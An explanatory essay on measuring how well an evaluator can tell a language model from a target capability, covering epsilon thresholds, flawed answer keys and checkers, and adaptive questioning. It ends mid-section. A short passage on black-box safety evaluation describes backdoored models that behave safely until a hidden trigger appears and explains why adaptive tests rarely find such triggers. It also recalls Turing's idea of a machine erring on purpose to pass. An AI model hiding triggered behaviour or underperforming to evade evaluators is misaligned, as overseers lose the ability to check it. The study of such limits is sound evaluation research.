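# Telling a learned model from a target capability: the evaluator's distinction, its advantage and the threshold epsilon

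## What it means to tell a model from a capability

People who build or buy language models make claims about what those models can do, such as translating a contract, finding the fault in a program, or answering a pharmacist's questions. One way to check such a claim is to put either the learned model or the real capability it is supposed to have in a black box, and see whether an evaluator can tell which one is inside. The evaluator sends questions into the box, reads the responses, and then accepts the box as the real capability or rejects it. If the evaluator accepts the model about as often as it accepts the real capability, it cannot tell the two apart, and the model passes.

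Murty, Paradise and Sharma stated this test for language models in *Pseudointelligence* (2023). They call the difference between the two acceptance rates the evaluator's distinction and compare it with a chosen number, epsilon (ε). Their definition combines Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game with the theory of pseudorandomness that computer scientists developed in the early 1980s.

### Turing's hidden players

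Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with a clearer one. He began with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to say which is the man. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and the man tries to mislead them. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before.

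Answering that question means comparing two error rates. If the interrogator is wrong in 40 per cent of the games against the machine, that figure means little until we know how often the same interrogator is wrong against a man. The original game provides that baseline.

Turing wanted the replies typewritten so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. Evaluators with only black-box access to a language model work under the same restriction. They see its responses to their queries, but not its program or the numbers it learned in training.

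Later in the paper Turing describes a version with a single hidden party, which he likens to an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would. The examiner couldn't have written these questions beforehand, because they depend on the sonnet and the replies. An adaptive query is one that may depend on the responses so far.

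### Randomness that depends on the observer

The formula comes from work on random numbers, not from Turing's game. A program can use a fixed rule to stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits. Because the rule determines every bit after the seed, the string is not strictly random, but it may still be random enough for the person who uses it.

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, explained "random enough" with a thought experiment in which one player flips a fair coin and the other bets on it. The bettor wins half the time whether he bets before the flip, while the coin is spinning, or while it is spinning and he has a pocket calculator. If he has a very powerful computer that photographs the spinning coin and quickly works out its speed and momentum, Blum and Micali suspect that he might win 51 per cent of the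 time. Only the bettor's equipment has improved, so they conclude that the randomness of an event is relative to the computing resources of whoever observes it.

Murty and colleagues retell the story with two players, Tessa and Obi, who toss a coin to decide who goes first. Tessa tosses and Obi calls. When Obi has only his eyesight, the toss is fair. If he has sensors that measure the initial conditions of the toss and a computer that finishes its calculations in a millisecond, he can easily call the coin correctly, and Tessa has good reason to object.

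The formal version needs a finite set of possible outcomes, a number ε between 0 and 1, and a class D of distinguishers, which are procedures that look at an outcome and accept or reject it. A source P is ε-pseudorandom against D if every distinguisher d in D satisfies

|Pr[d accepts an outcome from P] − Pr[d accepts a uniformly random outcome]| < ε,

where "uniformly random" means that all outcomes are equally likely.

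Whether a source is ε-pseudorandom depends on the class D of distinguishers. For example, a source that tosses a fair coin for its first bit and then alternates prints either 0101010101 or 1010101010. A distinguisher that reads only one of the ten positions finds a 1 there half the time, as it would with truly random bits, so its gap is zero. A distinguisher that reads two neighbouring positions and accepts when they are equal accepts truly random bits half the time but never accepts this source, so its gap is 0.5. The source is therefore ε-pseudorandom for every ε > 0 if D contains only distinguishers that read one position, but it fails for every ε up to and including 0.5 if D also contains one that compares neighbouring positions.

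Blum and Micali's own test is whether any efficient procedure, given the bits so far, can predict the next bit noticeably more than half the time. They derive a different test from Yao's *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982), which compares two acceptance rates: how often the same procedure outputs a 1 on the generator's output and how often it does so on truly random bits. They also credit Yao with the theorem that a source passes every efficient prediction test if and only if it passes every efficient comparison test.

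A language model responds to whatever someone types, whereas a string of bits is fixed, so the closer precedent for the 2023 definition is a test for functions rather than strings. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali give a tester access to a hidden function that maps one string of bits to another. The function comes either from a family that is easy to compute with a short key, or from the set of all functions of that size. The tester chooses inputs, sees the function's values, and outputs 0 or 1. The family passes if the tester outputs 1 with essentially the same probability in both cases. Goldreich and his co-authors note the analogy with Turing's test.

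The tester can use the values it has already seen to choose its next argument, which makes the test harder to pass. Not every application needs a function that passes this harder test. The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* gives the example of an encryption scheme that steps through its inputs with a counter. An attacker on that scheme sees the function's values only on inputs fixed in advance, so the scheme doesn't need protection against adaptive queries.

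### The definition of distinction

To get from hidden functions to language models, Murty and colleagues changed the standard of comparison. Where Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had a truly random function, they put a capability. Their definition has these parts:

- A model, g, is a mapping from queries to responses. It may be random, so that the same query brings different responses on different occasions.
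- A capability, μ, is a probability distribution over pairs of a query and a response. For a query x, μ(x) is a fresh sample from the acceptable responses to x. The capability can therefore sit in the black box and respond to queries just as a model does.
- An evaluator, e, is an algorithm with black-box access to whatever the box holds. It runs for a number of rounds, r. In each round it sends one query, which may be adaptive, and receives one response. After the last round it accepts or rejects.

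To accept, here, is to judge that the box holds the real capability. The evaluator gives no marks for style or helpfulness unless its rule for accepting happens to depend on them. Its distinction between the model and the capability is

dist_e(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|.

The model passes if this number is at most ε. If the number is larger, the evaluator can "ε-distinguish" the model from the capability. A distinction of exactly ε counts as a pass, whereas ε-pseudorandomness requires a gap strictly below ε. The difference rarely matters in practice, but a pass rule in a contract or protocol has to specify whether exactly ε passes.

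Each probability is the long-run fraction of times the evaluator would accept if the whole interaction, from the first query to the verdict, were repeated. The randomness in Pr[e accepts g] comes from the evaluator, which may choose its queries at random or toss a coin before its verdict, and from the model, if it can give different responses to the same query. The randomness in Pr[e accepts μ] comes from the evaluator and from the fresh samples that the capability returns.

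The model stays fixed in a distinction, whereas in the test for functions, Goldreich and colleagues also take the probability over the random choice of the function. Murty and colleagues go on to give a definition that lets training vary as well, with an allowed failure probability delta (δ), but a distinction is always defined for one finished model and one finished evaluator.

The model's acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether an evaluator can tell the model from the real capability, so the capability's rate must be measured too. Consider an evaluator that accepts the model in 60 per cent of its runs. If it accepts the capability in 62 per cent, the distinction is 0.02 and the evaluator can barely tell the two apart. If it accepts the capability every time, the distinction is 0.40. Comparing the rates also helps identify useless evaluators. One that accepts everything accepts the model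 every time, and one that ignores the responses and tosses a coin accepts it about half the time, but both have a distinction of zero because they accept the capability at the same rate as the model.

The absolute value means that a difference in either direction counts, so a model can fail by being better than the target capability. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine in the imitation game by setting it sums, because it would be far too accurate for a man. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Suppose the capability is arithmetic as ordinary adults do it, and the evaluator accepts when it finds no error in ten sums. If it accepts the adults 60 per cent of the time and a flawless model always, the distinction is 0.40, and the model fails at any ε below that.

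### One question with one right answer

In the simplest case the evaluator runs for a single round. It draws a question that has exactly one right answer, sends it into the box, and accepts if the response is right. The real capability always gives the right answer, so the evaluator accepts it with probability 1. Take a model that answers 90 per cent of such questions correctly. The evaluator accepts it with probability 0.90, and

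dist_e(g, μ) = |0.90 − 1.00| = 0.10.

The same model passes at ε = 0.15 and fails at ε = 0.05. Whoever sets the threshold decides how large a difference to tolerate.

Here the distinction equals the model's error rate, or one minus its accuracy, but the two differ when a question has more than one acceptable answer. Suppose the query asks for another word for "big", and the capability returns "large" half the time and "huge" half the time. The evaluator keeps a file of recorded responses in which the two words are equally common. In each run it draws one of them at random and accepts only if the box returns the same word. Murty and colleagues describe an ordinary test set in this way, with an evaluator that memorises samples from the capability, picks one and accepts only the recorded response.

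That evaluator accepts the real capability only half the time, because a fresh sample often differs from the recorded word. A model that always returns "large" also matches the recorded word half the time, so the distinction is zero even though the model's accuracy of 50 per cent looks poor.

A different evaluator sends the same query twice and accepts if the two responses differ. It accepts the capability half the time and never accepts this model, so its distinction is 0.5.

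### A claim about a model needs a named evaluator

So the same model, measured against the same capability, has a distinction of zero for one evaluator and 0.5 for another, and both figures are correct. Murty and colleagues' central claim rests on this dependence. They argue that calling a model intelligent really means calling it intelligent enough, which is meaningful only relative to a stated class of evaluators. Anyone who makes the claim should say which capability they mean and which evaluator they used. For example, "An evaluator that draws one question from this set, and accepts only the right answer, has a distinction of 0.10" meets this standard, but it is a much smaller claim than "The model can answer pharmacy questions", which does not.

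They present this as a departure from Turing. They argue that a machine that passes his test has fooled a particular interrogator, which alone does not show human-level learning or comprehension independent of any interrogator. The criticism is fair to the way people often use the Turing test, but a little unfair to Turing. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This forecast specifies a kind of evaluator, a limit on the questioning and a success rate, but Turing left all three open when he defined the game itself. Under the 2023 definition, no number can be calculated until someone has specified them.

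The standard of comparison is also narrower than Turing's. He compared a machine with a human being, and he liked the question-and-answer method because it could cover almost any field of human endeavour. Murty and colleagues compare a model with one stated capability at a time, so a model may pass the test for arithmetic but fail the test for writing sonnets.

In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) proposes a test that fixes the evaluator in advance. An AI agent of type B converses with a hidden partner, which is equally likely to be another B or an agent of type A instructed to pass as a B. If B guesses the partner's type correctly with probability at most ½ + ε, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. Because B is both the standard and the examiner, there is no need to decide who asks the questions, but the result depends on how well B asks them. A B that asks uninformative questions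 will count many agents as at least as intelligent as itself. Mitropolsky grants that the comparison holds only as far as B can evaluate, and says he does not know the right value of ε.

Murty and colleagues leave the choice of both the evaluator and the capability to the person who makes the claim. In the theory of pseudorandomness, the ideal is the uniform distribution, which is simple to define. They acknowledge that intelligence has no agreed mathematical definition like this. Whoever runs the test therefore has to supply μ, and any mistake in μ directly affects the distinction.

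## Writing the target capability down as a distribution

Supplying μ means deciding what to compare the model with, and that decision comes before any choice of evaluator or threshold. For pharmacy questions, whoever runs the test needs a probability for every pair of a query x and a response y. It is the product of two others:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x).

Here p(x) is how often the query x occurs, and p(y | x) is how often y is the response to x. The black box's output μ(x) is a sample from p(y | x).

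### How often each query occurs

The evaluator chooses the queries, so p(x) affects the distinction only if the evaluator draws its questions from p(x), as it does with an ordinary test set. Suppose 90 per cent of pharmacists' questions are about doses and 10 per cent are about drug interactions, and a model gets every dose right but half the interactions wrong. An evaluator that draws one question at these frequencies and accepts only a right answer has a distinction of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the evaluator's distinction for the same model is 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.25.

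In practice, a series of decisions about what to include determines p(x). *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Within each sector, it selected the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, so a score averaged over all the tasks counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it. Manual work has a probability of zero, as do tasks that need proprietary software or conversation with colleagues.

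### Which responses are acceptable

Some queries have so few acceptable responses that they fit on one line, but many have more. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a complete solution to a mathematical olympiad problem. The set of such solutions is too large to list because they differ in approach, detail, wording, spacing and punctuation.

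Since nobody can write the whole set down, a tester usually has either some samples from it or a way of checking membership. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that these are not equally informative. In one example, every question has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3, and the target is one of two kinds. Either answer 1 is always correct, together with 2 or 3 depending on the question, or 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. Asking a checker whether 1 is correct is enough to find out which kind the target is, but an expert who only ever demonstrates 2 or 3 reveals nothing about it. The paper is about training a model, but an evaluator with a file of expert answers has the same problem. When a response is missing from the file, the evaluator can't tell whether it is wrong or whether no expert happened to give it.

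### Four sources of a reference

The reference can come from an answer key, human experts, another model or a program that checks answers.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Can it answer a question invented during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | High to write, very low to reuse | Only the questions in it | No |
| Human experts | High in every run | What they know and have time for | Yes |
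| Another model | Low | Almost any question, with the model's own errors | Yes |
| Checking program | High to write, low per check | Questions with a criterion that a program can apply | It can judge a response, but only a solver can produce one |

The last column determines whether an adaptive evaluator can use the source. In the reference arm, such an evaluator may well ask questions it never asked the model, just as Turing's examiner would have asked different questions about a different sonnet. An answer key can serve as the reference arm only if its author limits the evaluator to a fixed list of questions and writes an answer to every one.

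Human experts can respond to anything in their field, but they are expensive. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave experts and models the same machine-learning research problems. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for the best model. Estimating an acceptance rate takes many runs, and a reference arm of 100 expert runs would cost over $900,000 at that rate.

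How the tester combines the experts' work also changes μ. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each task and took the best attempt as the baseline, so their standard is higher than a typical expert's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and used manual estimates for tasks with no successful attempt, so its reference is an expert who succeeds. In the language-understanding tests that *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviews, "human performance" was often the majority vote of several annotators, which is not any single annotator's performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations on chemical and biological risks, calls for reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. For a reference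 arm, the report should also give the rule for combining the participants' answers.

Another model is much cheaper to use as the reference and will respond to any question, but the test then measures whether the evaluator can tell one model from another. If the reference is a copy of the model under test, the distinction is zero for every evaluator, however bad the model is. Using several reference models helps less than it appears to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges together carry about as much information as two independent votes.

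For arithmetic, a checking program can supply the responses in the reference arm itself, because it can compute the sum. For proofs or software, a checker usually returns only a verdict, so the responses have to come from elsewhere. The tester can skip the reference arm if the real capability by definition always gives an acceptable response and the evaluator accepts whenever every response passes a perfect checker, because then Pr[e accepts μ] = 1. This shortcut fails if the evaluator uses anything besides the verdicts, or if the checker makes mistakes.

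### Acceptable is not the same as equally frequent

Because μ is a distribution, it specifies which responses are acceptable and how often the reference gives each one. The frequencies can make results misleading for testers who care only about acceptability.

Suppose every question in a set has two acceptable answers, A and B. Experts give A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. The evaluator has stored one expert's answer to each question. It asks a single question and accepts if the response matches the stored answer.

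In the reference arm, a second expert responds. Both experts say A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the second expert matches the stored answer with probability 0.68. A model that always says A matches the 80 per cent of the time that the stored answer is A. Its distinction is therefore 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, although it never gives a wrong answer. A model that says A on 85 per cent of questions and produces nonsense on the rest matches with probability 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so its distinction is zero.

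An evaluator with a checker that accepts any acceptable answer reverses the order:

| In the box | Matches stored answer | Distinction | Passes checker | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.68 | (reference) | 1.00 | (reference) |
| Model that always says A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model with 15 per cent nonsense | 0.68 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

At ε = 0.10, the faultless model fails with the stored answers and passes with the checker, and the faulty model does the opposite. Fifteen per cent is also the most nonsense a model can produce here with a distinction of exactly zero, because A is the answer most likely to match. If the tester allows a distinction of 0.10, a model needs to match only 58 per cent of the time, which it can do by answering A on 72.5 per cent of questions and producing nonsense on the other 27.5 per cent.

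The problem comes from treating agreement between experts as if it were accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) separates the two. In the example, the experts' accuracy is 1 and their agreement is 0.68. Real experts disagree about as much when they judge work. In Patwardhan and colleagues' blinded comparisons, expert graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time.

Replacing the second expert in the reference arm with the majority vote of five of these experts changes the result again. The majority answers A 94 per cent of the time and matches the stored answer with probability about 0.77, so the distinction of the model that always answers A falls from 0.12 to about 0.03.

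The right target depends on the claim. Joshi and colleagues argue that most question-answering systems need to give one good answer, not reproduce the habits of the person who demonstrated it. They support this with an extreme case in which every answer to every question is correct. A model can then be right without any training, but if there are infinitely many questions, no number of examples will teach it how often a particular expert gives each answer. Those frequencies do matter when a model is supposed to stand in for a population. For example, a model that always gives the most common answer would be useless for predicting how patients would fill in a questionnaire.

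When the reference is human work, the frequency of a response also depends on its style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files they showed to graders, but warn that graders may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An evaluator that rejects any response with an em dash could therefore have a large distinction without assessing the work itself.

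A tester who only cares whether responses are acceptable can remove both problems by putting a checker between the box and the evaluator. The evaluator then receives "acceptable" or "not acceptable" instead of the response, so it can't tell acceptable responses apart or see how often each one occurs. However, every error the checker makes directly affects the result.

### Queries that the distribution leaves out

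If p(x) is zero, p(y | x) is undefined, because it describes responses to a query that never occurs. But under the 2023 definition, the evaluator can send any query. In the pharmacy test, an evaluator might ask for the dose of a drug that doesn't exist, which is a sensible way to find out whether a model invents answers. If the reference is a file of real questions, it contains no response to that query.

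Ignoring the gap can invalidate the test. If the reference arm's software returns an error message for an unknown query, an evaluator can send such a query and accept whenever it receives the message. Its distinction is then 1, even though it hasn't tested any knowledge of pharmacy.

One remedy is to forbid these queries. Hanneke and colleagues do the equivalent in their theory, where a target may be undefined on some inputs and all data come from the inputs on which it is defined. This simplifies the mathematics but rules out the question about the imaginary drug. The alternative is to extend μ before the test by writing down what counts as acceptable outside the usual range, such as saying that no such drug exists. Human experts extend μ without being asked, because they reply to almost any question, but the tester still has to decide whether a puzzled pharmacist's reply belongs to the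 capability.

### Errors in the reference

References contain more mistakes than their authors expect. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 per cent of its questions. If the key serves as μ, a flawless model has a distinction of 0.10, and a model that has memorised the key, including its mistakes, has a distinction of zero. If real experts answer every question correctly in the reference arm, they also match the key only 90 per cent of the time. The flawless model's distinction is then zero, and the tester can see from the experts' low rate that something is wrong with the key. Measuring the reference arm is therefore useful even when its acceptance rate ought to be 1.

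Checkers can reject correct responses and accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counts the errors of two checkers on one model's responses to 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. For instance, it rejected 0.028672 because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. A language model used as a judge rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 wrong ones. If a tester assumes that the real capability always passes, the program's errors raise the measured distinction by about 0.10, and the judge's errors lower it by about 0.17.

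Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across the studies they survey, with exceptions. Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and on general-science questions they accept only 35 to 58 per cent of them. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. Even a formal proof checker such as Lean establishes only that a proof fits its formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

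Some of these errors are mistakes about which responses are acceptable. *TinyV* (2025) records a checker that rejected an answer for writing ∞ where the key had +∞. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a model that rejected a valid proof for using closed intervals instead of open ones, although the two constructions are equivalent. Software tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent and notes that some tests require the same class names as the stored solution. The μ that such a test uses represents the ability to solve the problem and also guess the maintainers' names, which nobody would choose as the target capability.

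### Conversations

In the 2023 definition, the evaluator remembers earlier rounds, but the model and the capability have no access to them. This suits a calculator but not a chatbot, whose replies depend on earlier turns. Without those turns, neither the model nor the capability can respond sensibly to a follow-up such as Turing's question about a winter's day.

The definition handles this without new mathematics. In each round, the tester uses the whole conversation so far, ending with the new question, as the query x, and p(y | x) becomes the distribution of acceptable next replies. Joshi and colleagues describe text generation similarly, with the prompt and everything generated so far as the current state.

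With this repair, μ has to cover far more queries. If there are 20 possible questions and two possible answers to each, there are 20 queries in the first round. In the third round there are 40 × 40 × 20 = 32,000, because each of the two earlier rounds could have produced any of 40 question-answer pairs. An answer key of that size is hardly practical, so a test with real conversations needs a live respondent.

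The tester also has to decide where the conversation history comes from. If it includes the box's own earlier replies, experts in the reference arm only continue conversations that experts began. If the evaluator is allowed to send any transcript, it can invent one in which the pharmacist has already recommended a dangerous dose, and μ must then specify how a good pharmacist would recover from a mistake that good pharmacists seldom make. If a system keeps notes between conversations, the tester must either clear them before each run or include them in the query.

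### A capability without a reference respondent

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) instead use "capability" to mean a property of the model under test. In their setup, the box never contains an ideal respondent.

The paper starts with a task, which consists of a distribution over items, such as questions, and a judge that turns an item and the model's output into a result, such as pass or fail. The evaluator sees only the result. A task family is the set of tasks that the claim covers, and a capability is any summary that depends only on how the model's results are distributed on each task in the family. In the paper's arithmetic example, each pair of whole numbers is a separate task, and the judge is a program that checks whether the output equals the sum. The summary might be the list of error rates on all the tasks, or just the highest error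 rate.

For a single task, the two approaches can give the same number. If the judge passes every response the reference could give, an evaluator that asks one question and accepts when the response passes has a distinction equal to the model's error rate on the task. The model that gives nonsense 15 per cent of the time scores 0.15 under both approaches.

With several tasks, the two measures differ. If doses and interactions are separate tasks, the pharmacy model's error rates on them are 0 and 0.5, so its worst error rate is 0.5. Finding the worst rate doesn't require deciding how often pharmacists ask about interactions, a choice that moved the distinction from 0.05 to 0.25. Wu and colleagues also let the evaluator send queries from outside the target tasks. This causes no difficulty because no reference has to answer those queries.

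They give up the comparison. An error rate of 0.05 doesn't show whether pharmacists do better or worse on the same questions, so a claim that a model answers as well as a pharmacist still needs pharmacists in a reference arm. Without that arm, there is also no second acceptance rate to reveal a faulty judge, and a correct answer that the judge rejects counts as the model's error. Wu and colleagues also use ε differently, as the most that the evaluator's estimate may differ from the model's true capability, rather than as a pass mark for the model. A very bad model can therefore satisfy their condition at a tiny ε if the evaluator measures its capability accurately.

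## Choosing the evaluator's questions and its rule for accepting

Once μ is written down, the tester needs an evaluator, which consists of two rules under the 2023 definition. The query rule determines the next query from the responses so far, possibly using randomness. The verdict rule uses the full record of queries and responses to return "accept" or "reject".

Some evaluators choose their queries without using the responses, so they could list every query before the run starts. Cryptographers call such an evaluator non-adaptive. *From Non-Adaptive to Adaptive Pseudorandom Functions* (Haitner and Berman, 2011) describes it as one that prepares its calls in advance. The list may still be random, as long as the responses don't affect it.

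### Existing tests as evaluators

Murty and colleagues describe several common kinds of test in these terms. A fixed test set is the one-question evaluator already described, which accepts only the recorded answer. Published benchmarks usually put every question to the model and report the percentage of right answers, without stating whether a score such as 87 per cent is high enough to accept the model.

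A model can do well on a fixed test set by learning a shortcut. Suppose the longest of four options is correct in 90 per cent of the pharmacy questions in a test set. A model that always picks the longest option has a distinction of 0.10 for the one-question evaluator, even though it uses no knowledge of pharmacy.

A tester builds an adversarially filtered test by giving seed questions to an auxiliary model and keeping only those it fails to answer correctly as a challenge set. In some versions, human annotators rewrite a question until the auxiliary model gets it wrong. More seed questions and a stronger auxiliary model generally produce a harder set.

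The result depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose there are 1,000 seed questions, the auxiliary model gets 900 right, and the model under test gets 950 right. On the full set, the one-question evaluator has a distinction of 0.05. If all 50 of the tested model's errors are among the 100 questions the auxiliary model gets wrong, the distinction on the challenge set is 0.50. If its errors are independent of the auxiliary model's, about five of them are in the challenge set and the distinction is still about 0.05. If the tester uses the model under test as its own auxiliary, the challenge set contains only that model's errors, so the distinction is 1 however good the model is, provided it repeats its answers.

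Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recorded answers are wrong and the auxiliary model answers those 20 questions correctly. The filter marks its answers as errors and keeps all 20 questions. If it keeps 100 questions in total, the share of wrong answers in the key rises from 2 per cent to 20 per cent.

In model-written tests, a language model helps write the queries. Murty and colleagues cite one method in which people write templates and a model fills in the blanks, and another in which one model writes questions and a second selects those relevant to a particular capability. These methods produce questions with little effort, but an answer key can't serve as the reference for questions that a model has just written.

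### An evaluator that searches for failures

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts its questions to the model during the test, which none of these query rules has to do. A language model called the profiler analyzes the tested model's errors and writes new questions to cause more of them.

The process starts with an ordinary benchmark, such as a set of legal questions, and a written description of what counts as a question in that field. The model under test answers the benchmark. The profiler receives the questions, the model's answers, a mark showing whether each answer was right, and the reasoning the model wrote before answering. It then proposes a kind of failure and writes a question to test for it. The system keeps questions for which a judge model marks the tested model's answer as wrong, and measures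 how much these questions differ so that the collection stays varied. Finally, it groups the questions and summarises each group as a "task", a short description in plain English of what the tested model gets wrong.

Brown and colleagues report hundreds of such tasks for models released in 2024 and early 2025, whereas an earlier system produced eight. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstated how closely progress in quantum computing is linked to progress towards artificial general intelligence, and o3-mini tended to repeat a falsehood if it appeared several times in the prompt.

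The choice of profiler made a large difference. In an experiment that measured how far a model's forecasts broke the rules of probability, GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1 as profiler and 0.33 with the weaker Llama 3.1 70B. Reading the model's reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions, but generally not harder questions about politeness or common misconceptions. Questions written to be hard for a strong model were usually hard for weaker ones too, but the forecasting questions aimed at o1-mini were unusually easy for other models.

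Under the 2023 definition, an evaluator with black-box access sees the model's reasoning only if the reasoning counts as part of the response. If it does, the reference would have to supply reasoning too, and the evaluator could easily tell a pharmacist's notes from a model's by their style.

The system has a rule for choosing questions but none for accepting or rejecting the model, since its output is a description of the model's weaknesses. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that scores from adaptive tests are hard to interpret because the questions are deliberately difficult for one particular model. Running the same search against pharmacists would help by providing a reference. Suppose the tester rejects whenever the search finds a failure within 50 questions, and this happens in 90 per cent of runs against the model. If it also happens in 85 per cent of runs against pharmacists, the distinction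 is only 0.05. Few testers could carry out the pharmacist runs, because a pharmacist would have to be on hand to answer each new question. The model runs are much less demanding. Brown and colleagues estimate that about 50 successful questions take roughly a million tokens (word fragments) of input and 10,000 of output.

A newer system suggests how much a search gains from feedback. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. It reports finding 2.5 times more failures per question than random questioning. The search also costs less per failure than alternatives with a similar success rate, because judging the answers uses far more tokens than planning the questions. The experiments cover only English transcripts and OpenAI's models.

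The same assistant might fail on 4 per cent of random questions and on 10 per cent of the questions chosen by a search for failures. The 4 per cent figure describes ordinary use, provided the random questions resemble those of real users. The 10 per cent figure describes how well the search works, not how often users will see the assistant fail.

### What adaptive questions add

A search can beat random questioning only if the responses contain clues about where the errors are. For example, a catalogue might have 2²⁰ entries (about a million), each numbered with a string of 20 bits, and a model might describe every entry correctly except the newest. When the evaluator asks which entry is the newest, both the model and the real capability name the right one. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand which entry that is, but it has a checker that recognises a wrong description.

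An adaptive evaluator needs two queries. It asks which entry is newest, then asks for a description of that entry, and rejects if the description is wrong. It always rejects the model and never rejects the capability, so its distinction is 1.

A non-adaptive evaluator that asks about 1,000 entries chosen at random includes the newest entry with probability 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.001. If it rejects whenever it finds a wrong description, its distinction is also about 0.001. Adding a question that asks which entry is newest doesn't help, because the evaluator gets the answer only after it has fixed its other questions.

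Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, study such gaps for algorithms that check whether a large object has some property by looking at small parts of it. For some properties, the gap between adaptive and non-adaptive algorithms is exponential. They also consider algorithms that send queries in batches, with each batch chosen using the responses to earlier ones, and prove that these algorithms become more powerful as the number of batches grows. Batches suit a test written by human experts, who can read a hundred responses and then write another hundred questions. In the catalogue example, two batches of one question each are enough.

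Now suppose the wrong entry is in a random place and the other responses give no clue to its location. If the first query misses, it rules out only the entry it checked, and the error is equally likely to be in any of the others. After 1,000 different queries, the probability of having found the error is 1,000/2²⁰, whether or not the query rule is adaptive.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a more general version. If a model errs on a share p of all inputs, and those inputs are randomly located in a suitable sense, m adaptive queries find an error with probability at most m × p. If it errs on one input in 10,000, 100 queries find an error with probability at most 1 per cent. The paper studies models that behave safely until an input contains a hidden trigger.

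So the value of an adaptive evaluator depends on how errors arise. Mistakes from gaps in training often cluster by subject or by form of question, which would explain why the searches by Brown and colleagues and in *Evaluation-as-Search* find so many. Inputs similar to a secret trigger planted in the model may cause no errors, so an adaptive evaluator has little advantage in looking for the trigger.

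### Asking the same question twice

Some differences show up only when the evaluator repeats a query, though it can plan the repeats in advance. Suppose every question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the capability chooses between them by tossing a fair coin each time it responds. The model's developer tossed a coin once for each question and stored the result, so the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

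An evaluator that doesn't know the stored results and asks each question once receives a random sequence of As and Bs from either system. If the developer's tosses count as part of the randomness, as the choice of function does in the test by Goldreich and colleagues, every sequence is equally likely from both systems. The distinction is then zero for every verdict rule.

If the evaluator asks one question twice and accepts when the answers differ, its distinction is 0.5, as it was with "large" and "huge". If it asks the question five times and accepts when at least two answers differ, it accepts the capability with probability 1 − 1/16, and the distinction rises to about 0.94.

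Testers can also repeat a question unintentionally by running the evaluator many times against one finished model. Suppose an evaluator asks a single question and accepts if the answer is A. Over many runs, it accepts the capability half the time and the model either always or never, so its distinction under the 2023 definition is 0.5. The tester can detect this difference only by combining runs that asked the same question.

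A tester needs to repeat questions only if the claim concerns how often the capability gives each answer, as with the patients' questionnaire.

### The rule for accepting

The verdict rule can change the result as much as the questions can. Suppose a capability is always right and a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others. An evaluator that asks one question has a distinction of 0.01.

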